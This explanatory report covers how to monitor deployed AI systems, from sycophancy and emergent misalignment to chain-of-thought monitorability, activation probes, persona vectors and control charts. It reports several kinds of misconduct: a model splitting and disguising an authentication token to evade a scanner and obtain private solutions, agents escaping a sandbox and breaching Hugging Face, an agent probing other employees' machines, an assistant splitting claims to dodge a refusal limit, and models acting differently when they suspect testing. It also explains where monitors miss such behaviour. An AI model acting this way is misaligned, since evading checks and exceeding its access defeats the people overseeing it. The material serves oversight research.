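OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused the problem by weakening the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives figures for the ratings, the A/B test or the sycophancy itself, so outsiders cannot judge how strong any of the signals were.

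The ratings were part of the training reward and also one of the measures in the A/B test. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people, so the favourable A/B result was poor evidence against sycophancy. The insurer would make the same mistake if it trained its assistant on customer satisfaction and then took higher satisfaction as proof that the assistant had become fairer. In OpenAI's case, the model's behaviour changed while the written rule stayed the same, and the release tests did not measure that change.

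OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches because of qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour in areas that nobody thought to test. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues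 call the effect emergent misalignment.

In control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspected that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than the code itself. In another experiment, the misalignment appeared only when the user's message contained a particular trigger word, so a test without that word would have missed it.

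Later studies disagree about how common and how stable the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping, because their models kept improving at the task after misalignment began to appear. The two results are compatible if a developer accepts some loss of performance.

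*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an objection by Minder and colleagues to the whole design. They argue that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that experimenters should mix in ordinary data.

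Signals developers already have are poor substitutes for testing behaviour. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), a monitor based on training loss, the usual measure of how well a model is learning its task, missed 47% of the versions that gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. Inspecting the training data can fail too. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write number sequences and filtered out 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

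*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect better than many earlier studies, which used at most about fifty questions, and sometimes fewer than ten, and combined the results into one rate. Its benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and compares each model before and after fine-tuning. It leaves out items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. It also tracks general ability, since a model that has become less capable can look misaligned.

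For 12 of their 13 training datasets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself explains the effect. Across eight open models, fine-tuned versions with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had got worse. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some differences between individual models may be due to chance.

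If the insurer's developers fine-tune the assistant on old refusals, they should therefore test whether it answers customers' questions honestly and treats groups equally, as well as testing its refusals. They should run each test before and after fine-tuning and report the results separately.

### Reviewing whole sequences of actions

An agent can break a rule through a series of steps that each comply with it. The insurer's assistant is not allowed to refuse a claim above $20,000, but it may divide a claim into buildings and contents. Suppose it divides a $24,000 claim into $14,000 for the kitchen and $10,000 for the furniture, then refuses both. Checking each step separately would reveal no violation, because the division and both refusals are permitted. A reviewer would have to look at all three steps together to see that the assistant had refused a $24,000 claim.

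OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a case from internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to get them from the evaluation system. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a secret code that grants access. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and put them back together while its program was running, so the complete token never appeared in one place for the scanner to find.

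The scanner checked each piece of text for a token and found none. A reviewer of the whole sequence would ask what the steps were meant to achieve, and would see a blocked action followed by a disguised version of it. The review would have been easy in this case because the model's comments and reasoning explicitly included the aim of getting around the scanner. If a model's comments and reasoning did not reveal such an aim, the reviewer would have only its actions to judge.

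OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the sequence as it develops and can stop a session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no detection rate or number of false alarms, and it tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that had prompted it to build them. Its idea of low severity is also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

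### Goal drift

During a long task, an agent may gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, explain that the original instructions lose influence as the task goes on. An agent works from a running text that contains its instructions, and every search result, error message and partial answer makes that text longer. As the instructions become a smaller part of the text, the agent increasingly tries to be consistent with its recent steps.

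The paper proposes two control loops. A fast loop repeats the original instructions at intervals, keeps an explicit list of current goals, and triggers new planning when the agent starts to stray. A slow loop revises the goal itself, or asks a person, when the fast loop keeps failing. This is a position paper without measurements, so it doesn't show how often agents drift or how well the loops work. OpenAI's account offers some support. The company says its models remembered instructions less well on long runs and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer, but it again gives no figures.

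An overseer can look for goal drift by tracking how the rate of breaches changes over a run. Suppose the assistant works through 300 claims in one session and must contact each customer before refusing a claim for missing documents. If it skips this step in 1% of such refusals among the first 100 claims and 12% among the last 100, it is probably losing the instruction, provided the later claims are not harder. The session average would hide this increase. The model that split the token had a different problem, since it had retained the restriction and worked around it. Repeating the instructions might help an agent that loses them, but it would probably do little for one that works around them.

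### When people disagree about values

All these signals need a reference, but people who disagree about values do not share one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask how to define the "relevant human" whose reasons a system should track. After the sycophancy case, OpenAI conceded that no single default could suit every preference among the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. The objection is that an alignment score only measures agreement with whoever chose the reference, and people may disagree about whether a change is drift or progress.

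One reply is that people agree on more than the objection suggests. Claimants and shareholders may disagree about how much proof to demand after a flood, but few people in either group would defend refusing a valid claim because of the customer's grammar. The law and the policy wording settle many other cases. The insurer can therefore monitor the system against a minimum standard, though this doesn't help with the disputed cases.

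An overseer can also detect a change without deciding which position is right. Bhatia and colleagues could show that a model had become more supportive of immigration without saying whether it should. But someone still has to choose the topics and decide whether the change calls for action.

OpenAI's answer was to let users adjust the model's personality and to explore democratic ways of setting its defaults. Individual choice suits a chatbot's tone better than insurance. Two customers with the same policy can't each choose how strictly the company judges their claims, because other customers pay for lenient decisions through their premiums.

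The insurer can instead keep several references and report them separately. Suppose a panel of claimants considers 30 of 100 refusals too harsh, while a panel of other policyholders considers 10 too harsh. The average of 20 describes neither group. If both panels object to 20 refusals the next quarter, the average is unchanged, although the claimants are now more satisfied and the other policyholders less. Separate figures show this shift, but the company's management still has to decide which group should prevail. It should record the decision and its date next to the signal, so that a later change of policy isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant.

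## Reasoning traces and internal activations as signals

The case of the split token was easy to judge because the model had written down what it was trying to do. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. It can contain calculations, guesses and plans. An audit shows that a decision was wrong, and a log shows what an agent did, but a trace may also show why. Anyone with access to the model itself can also use its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, as evidence.

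Overseers differ in how much of a model's reasoning and activations they can see. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: the activations, the raw trace, a processed version such as a vendor's summary, and the explanation that users see. Each step away from the activations can lose or distort information. A summary may leave out the doubts and reversals that would have shown how unsure the model was. If the insurer's assistant runs on a vendor's computers, the claims manager may see only the summary, and the customer sees only the reason in the refusal letter.

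### How a second model reads a trace

Nobody at the insurer can read 10,000 traces a day, so a second language model has to act as the monitor. Its prompt contains the first model's task, a description of the behaviour to look for, and the transcript. The monitor estimates the probability that the behaviour occurred, and an estimate above some threshold raises an alarm.

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, tested how much an agent's reasoning trace helps a monitor. Each agent had a main task, such as finding an election result on Wikipedia, and a side task, such as installing a program, to complete without alerting the monitor. The monitor did not see the side-task instruction. METR set each threshold so that 5% of benign runs triggered an alarm.

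Monitors caught 52% of the runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task when they saw only its actions and outputs, and 80% when they also saw its raw reasoning trace. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had summaries of its traces instead of the originals. METR corrected these figures in July 2026, having first reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 instead of 28.

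The rates are averages over weak and strong monitors, and more capable monitors caught more. The test used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and about six innocent runs determined each threshold. Most agents made little effort to be discreet, so the monitors might do worse against agents that hide their side tasks more consistently.

If the same rates applied to the insurer's 200 daily errors, a monitor would catch 104 of them from the actions alone and 160 with traces. In both cases it would raise about 490 false alarms on the 9,800 correct decisions, so with traces about a quarter of its 650 alarms would be real. These figures are probably optimistic, because an agent that pursues a second task tends to leave signs of it, while an honest mistake may look like ordinary reasoning.

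### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor can use the information available to detect it more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict.

A trace can be faithful without making the behaviour monitorable. Suppose the assistant refuses a claim after a long calculation under the policy's depreciation clause, and its trace records the steps it relied on, including a subtle mistake. A monitor that doesn't understand the clause will pass the refusal. A monitor can also catch a bad decision when the trace is unfaithful. Suppose the assistant refuses a claim because of its clumsy English, but the trace gives a missing receipt as the reason. A monitor that finds the receipt in the file can still catch the refusal.

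Li and colleagues ran two experiments to show that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analysed computer code for security flaws. Tests on its activations gave some evidence that its stated reasoning influenced its answers. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded 59 of the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Although the jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, it matched the human grade only 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. Two people agreed moderately well on the same material, so the jury's low accuracy came at least partly from its own limits.

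In the second experiment, some questions included a claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer in all 22 selected cases, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the traces added nothing. Seven attempts to locate the claim's influence inside the model failed. Most traces mentioned the expert, but that doesn't show that they described how the claim affected the answer. Li and colleagues urge readers to interpret both experiments narrowly because neither proves a trace faithful or unfaithful.

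Many faithfulness tests check whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that it used. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. It also reports an objection by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful under other measures.

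The source of a piece of information also affects whether it appears in the trace. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models questions together with evidence of a person's preferences, such as political views. The evidence arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, for example as emails that the model had apparently retrieved. They measured how often answers followed the preference while the trace recorded no decision to do so:

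unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose traces record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without recording it. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

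The insurer's assistant gets much of its information from claim files it opens with a tool. A handler's note that a customer "seems difficult" could therefore influence a refusal without appearing in the trace. Gema and colleagues tested personal preferences rather than insurance files, so the manager would have to check this with pairs of claims, one with such a note and one without.

### Measuring monitorability

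OpenAI tests its models with a suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

- An intervention test changes something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and asks the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- A process test uses problems with few valid solutions and asks which steps the model took.
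- An outcome-property test asks the monitor to predict something that the testers can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The monitor sees only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The two rates are the same as an AI judge's sensitivity and specificity, so the insurer's judge, with 0.80 and 0.95, would score 0.76. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags half of cases at random scores 0.25.

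Guan and colleagues found that monitorability generally improves as traces get longer, and that monitors that can read the trace do substantially better than those that see only actions. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, an independent post, calls their evaluation suite the most comprehensive so far but considers how to evaluate monitorability an open question.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

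OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported in *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card describes the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability as "substantial". Most of the decrease came from shorter traces, some nearly empty, that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closed when traces were longer, but not everywhere. On some health questions, an opinion the testers had inserted influenced Astra's answers, while the trace gave reasons that looked independent of it.

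Monitors given everything did worse on Astra at most lengths, while monitors given only its actions did better. Astra could also do much more without writing any reasoning.

Another measure, controllability, is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its trace, such as writing only in lowercase. OpenAI wants controllability to be low, because a model with little control over its trace is less likely to be able to disguise its reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

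OpenAI qualified the findings, saying that Astra escaped monitors largely in tests that instructed it to, and that the company had seen no evidence that the model could conceal reasoning inside unrelated text. The company released Astra because other tests suggested better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

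A monitor produced those flags, so a lower count could partly mean that it missed more. Astra's more transparent actions are evidence against this, but the counts alone can't rule it out. The insurer could face the same problem. Suppose an update to the assistant shortens its traces, so that the monitor catches 60% of errors instead of 80%, while errors rise from 200 to 250 a day. The monitor then catches 150 errors instead of 160, and its total alarms fall from 650 to about 638. The manager's dashboard shows a slight improvement even though the assistant has become worse. She can guard against this by tracking the length of the traces and testing the monitor on known errors after every update.

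In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models can do more without a trace if they predict text better before any further training or have certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, meaning a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their traces. Inc. Russia also reports from the study that models with more control over their traces were no better at getting past monitors in separate tests. It adds that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power, which creates commercial pressure against using it.

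The evidence from other developers is mixed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its traces remained legible and informative. Anthropic found slightly more controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version. TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* relays an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that show less of their reasoning, but the sources are anonymous and give no measurements.

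### Activation probes

If a trace is short or empty, developers can look for evidence in the activations. Probes that predict whether an answer is correct can also detect behaviour if they are trained on different labels. For example, if the insurer runs its own model, it could train a probe to detect when the assistant refuses a claim for missing documents without first contacting the customer.

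1. The developers collect labelled examples: 500 refusals in which the assistant contacted the customer and 500 in which it didn't. They run each through the model and record the activations at one layer, typically thousands of numbers.
2. A simple classifier finds the weights, w, that best separate the two groups. These weights define a direction in activation space, and refusals without contact tend to lie further along it.
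3. For a new refusal with activations h, the probe computes a score, s = w·h + b, where b is a constant. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability.
4. The developers set a threshold using proper refusals that they kept out of training, for example so that only 1% of them exceed it. They then count how many improper refusals the probe catches in another set of new cases.

Suppose there are only two activations instead of thousands, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A refusal with activations (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. A refusal with activations (0.5, 0.8) scores 1 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.8, which gives a probability of 0.31.

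A probe can score well in testing without revealing anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect three steps in the security analyses, such as identifying a vulnerability. They fed each trace back into the model and averaged the activations over the first 256 tokens of reasoning. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have picked up only what the model had just read.

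One experiment tested whether a probe's direction affected the model's answers by replacing each activation's component along that direction with an average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while doing the same with each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11. The difference is suggestive but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The experiment didn't test whether the probe works when the reasoning trace leaves something out, which is when a probe would be most useful to an overseer.

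### Persona vectors

A persona vector applies the same idea to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers at Anthropic (Chen and colleagues) introduced the method in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, from which an automated procedure produces answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

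v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Suppose each answer has two activations, which average (1.6, 1.3) for sycophantic answers and (1.0, 0.5) for other answers. The difference between these averages is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product of v and an answer's activations measures how far the answer lies along this direction. The sycophantic average scores 2.0 and the other average scores 1.0, so an answer with activations (1.5, 1.0), which scores 1.7, is closer to the sycophantic group.

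Developers can track this score during training by putting the same questions to each saved version of the model. If the average score climbs from 1.1 to 1.5, the model may be becoming more sycophantic, and they can test its behaviour before releasing it. They can also compute the score for each answer in a conversation to see whether the assistant becomes more flattering as a customer grows angrier. Developers can subtract some of the vector from the activations to suppress the trait, but the score then no longer measures the model's unmodified behaviour.

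Later work derived ten vectors from the five-factor model of personality, one for each end of each factor, and showed that they can be combined. Somebody still has to choose the right trait to measure, and can miss it, as happened when OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o didn't measure sycophancy. A rise in the score is only a reason to test behaviour, because the vector may capture something that accompanies the trait in the examples, such as a warmer tone.

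### Probes in live monitoring

OpenAI now uses activation probes in its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers. Probes check a model's activations for suspicious patterns, reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether to involve a person.

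OpenAI tested the system on records from July 2026, when its agents escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In September, during live use, a model reached the internet during training because of a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

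The September case is stronger evidence than the replay, which OpenAI ran after it knew what had happened. Neither case shows what the probes contributed, because all the layers worked together. Business Today gives no figures for false alarms or missed incidents.

### How far to rely on these signals

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring reasoning traces as one safeguard among several. They consider traces a unique but fragile opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave, and accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

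Traces are most useful when actions are ambiguous. If a model does badly on a test, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. A trace can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. Exame reports that OpenAI studied six models in November and found such suspicions in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it analysed. An overseer who knows this will give less weight to good behaviour in that test.

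The strongest recent evidence against relying on traces comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that seeing a trace can make a monitor miss more violations. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace.

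| Agent under observation | Caught from actions | Caught from actions and trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (METR) | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised traces (METR) | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra (AI Security Institute, in Exame) | 81% | 49% |

The tests differ in tasks and monitors, so the rows aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records behind the last row nor a reason for the result. The monitor may have classified a violation as acceptable because the trace contained a plausible explanation for it. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process raw traces only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective.

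Traces are more useful for oversight when a harmful act requires reasoning that the model has to write down. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task needed, which supports using traces for long and difficult tasks. But models can do a growing range of tasks without a trace. The insurer's assistant probably needs little written reasoning to refuse a claim unfairly, so the manager should treat a breach recorded in a trace as a good reason to investigate, but a clean trace as only weak evidence that a decision was fair. She can also run one monitor on actions alone and another on actions and traces, and send a claim to a person if either flags it. This would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

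### Proposals for disclosure

Customers such as the insurer can't measure most of this themselves. Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report five indicators:

| Indicator | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access | Raw traces and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the traces, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
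| Faithfulness | Scores on several tests, since no single test detects every kind of unfaithful trace |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the trace than with actions alone |

An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that all three fully reported uplift but only partly reported the other four. Differences in tests and definitions made the companies hard to compare, and outsiders could rarely check the results. For the insurer, detection and uplift matter most, ideally measured on tasks that resemble claims handling.

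Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues that developers publish externally verified figures for "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Shah and Dragan would require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor. Winter (2026) likewise argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not make AI systems harder to scrutinize.

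Disclosure alone may not preserve monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability. OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's monitorability but released the model anyway. In the system card, published the same day, it promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

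Li and colleagues propose a standard for individual claims about traces. Anyone making a claim would name the property in question, the kind of trace examined and every link in the argument, and would mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their experiment with expert endorsements, the evidence supports using the monitor to flag influenced answers in similar cases, but not presenting the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. By the same standard, the insurer could use traces to select refusals for review, but it would need further evidence before quoting a trace to a customer as the reason for a refusal.

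## When a change in a signal counts as a deviation

Audited errors, drift scores and a monitor's alarms vary from day to day. The claims manager has to decide which claims to send for review, and when to conclude that the assistant itself has deviated from its reference. Both decisions need a threshold, and the second also needs a baseline.

### Choosing a baseline

A baseline records how a signal behaved while the system was working acceptably. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that in industrial quality control, the expected value is either a target or an estimate from a preliminary period. The choice matters if the system was never good enough. If the assistant had always got 4% of claims wrong, that rate would look normal compared with its own history but too high compared with a target of 2%.

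The preliminary period should include ordinary variation, such as weekends and winter storms, and be long enough to give a stable average. Ten days of audits find about 100 errors, give or take 10, so the estimated daily average could easily be off by one error.

The manager must also decide whether the baseline should stay fixed. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) gives two ways to measure change in a language model's responses:

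D(p_t, p_(t−1)) or D(p_t, p_0)

Here p_t is the distribution of responses in period t, p_0 is the original distribution, and D measures the distance between two distributions. The first formula compares each period with the one before, and the second with the original.

If the assistant's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, a comparison with the previous month shows nothing unusual. A month of audits covers about 15,000 claims, and chance alone typically changes the measured rate by 0.16 points between two months. After a year, the rate has risen from 2% to 3.2%, or from 200 errors a day to 320. The difference from the first month is then 1.2 points, more than six times what chance would typically produce.

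A control chart raises an alarm when a value falls outside limits based on earlier values. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that answered 50 questions and learned from each other. The right answers to ten of the questions kept changing, so healthy agents had to change too. Limits fixed early in the simulation produced repeated false alarms as the agents learned, while limits based on the latest 200 steps mostly avoided them.

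The researchers then made one agent give useless replies to the other agents' questions, raising the rate to 75%. The updating chart detected the change when the rate reached that level within 10 steps. When the rise took 800 steps, the chart's limits shifted along with it and the chart largely missed the change, even though the other agents became less accurate.

Helm and colleagues also prove that an updating chart can detect a lasting jump only until the new values fill its window. If the insurer's chart used the last 30 days, a jump from 2% to 3% would look normal after 30 days. The proof assumes independent observations, an assumption that did not hold even in their simulation. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept legitimate learning and catch every slow attack.

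This trade-off is most serious for signals that measure how an agent behaves but not how well. Legitimate learning changes an agent's answers, but it shouldn't raise the audited error rate, so the manager can keep a fixed reference for errors. An updating baseline is more useful for detecting sudden changes. When Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes to hosted models, they flagged a change only if the test result was high both in absolute terms and relative to a running average of 100 earlier results, because some endpoints fluctuated much more than others. The insurer could use both types of baseline and record who approved each change to the fixed one.

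### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how well an observer separates a signal from noise. When a monitor checks decisions, flagging a wrong one is a hit and passing it is a miss. Flagging a right one is a false alarm and passing it is a correct rejection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

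The theory separates the ability to tell the two cases apart from the willingness to raise an alarm. If the monitor's scores for right and wrong decisions follow two normal curves of equal width, sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. (An AI judge's sensitivity is a different measure, the hit rate.) A monitor that catches 90% of wrong decisions and flags 5% of right ones has z values of 1.28 and −1.64, so d′ is about 2.9. The criterion is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm, and a common measure of its position is

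c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here c is 0.18, and a positive value means that the monitor leans slightly towards silence.

Moving the criterion trades misses for false alarms but leaves d′ the same. If the insurer wants only 1% false alarms from this monitor, the hit rate falls to about 73%. To improve both rates, it needs a better signal.

A d′ of 2.9 is optimistic, since it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.79 in the 2024 tests, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor with that d′ would catch only about 31% of wrong decisions.

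### Setting the threshold from costs

The rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost also determines where the criterion should be. On small claims, let a quick review cost $5 and an uncorrected error $200. If p is the probability that a decision is wrong, a review that always finds and corrects the error is worthwhile when

p × 200 > 5, or p > 5/200 = 2.5%

If reviewers corrected only 80% of the errors, each review would save less and the threshold would rise to 5/160, or 3.1%. The rule also depends on calibrated probabilities. If the assistant is overconfident, it will underestimate its chance of error, and many claims that belong above the threshold will fall below it.

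The same reasoning applies to the assistant as a whole. Suppose an investigation costs $2,000, and finding a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% a day earlier prevents 100 errors that would cost $20,000 in total. The manager should investigate once the probability of such a rise exceeds 10%. Switching the assistant off costs far more, so the manager should have stronger evidence before doing so.

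### Why most alarms are false

The monitor that catches 90% of the 200 wrong decisions scores 180 hits a day. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 right decisions, which adds 490 false alarms. Of its 670 alarms, only 180, or 27%, are real:

180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 0.27

Confusing this 27% with the 90% hit rate is a form of the base-rate fallacy, which is the neglect of how rare an event is. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins. The same is true for the insurer. Catching all 200 errors would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 29%, but cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of correct decisions, with the same hit rate, would raise it to 65%.

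If the insurer has to keep the same monitor and can only move its criterion, the costs look like this:

| Policy | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | – | $40,000 |
| Flag 5% of right decisions | 180 | 490 | 27% | $7,350 |
| Flag 1% of right decisions | 145 | 98 | 60% | $12,215 |
| Review everything | 200 | 9,800 | 2% | $50,000 |

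Each review costs $5 and each missed error costs $200. The policy with more false alarms is much cheaper, because a 27% chance of an error is far above the 2.5% threshold ($5/$200). Only 0.2% of the decisions it passes are wrong, so reviewing those would cost more than it saves. The calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally careful through 490 false alarms a day, but people who see many false alarms may start to ignore them.

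A high share of false alarms matters more when responding to an alarm is expensive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* warns that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding.

The total number of alarms can also help detect a change in the assistant, even though most individual alarms are false. On ordinary days the total averages around 670, with a standard deviation of about 25. If errors rise from 200 to 300, the expected total rises to 755, which is more than three standard deviations above average. But if the monitor becomes slightly stricter and flags 6% of right decisions instead of 5%, the total rises by a similar amount, to 768. A jump in alarms therefore justifies an extra audit but doesn't prove that the assistant has become worse.

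### Cumulative sum charts

The daily audit of 500 claims finds ten errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3.13. A traditional control chart uses a three-sigma rule, which raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from the average. For the insurer, that means 20 errors or more. If the error rate rose to 3%, the average would be only 15, so most days would still raise no alarm.

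A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up small excesses over several days:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − expected value − k)

Here x(t) is the number of errors on day t, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. The allowance k is subtracted each day so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. It is usually half the rise that the chart should detect, which is 2.5 for a rise from 10 to 15. With h at 12.5, six days after such a rise might look like this:

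| Day | Errors found | Errors − 10 − 2.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 17 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
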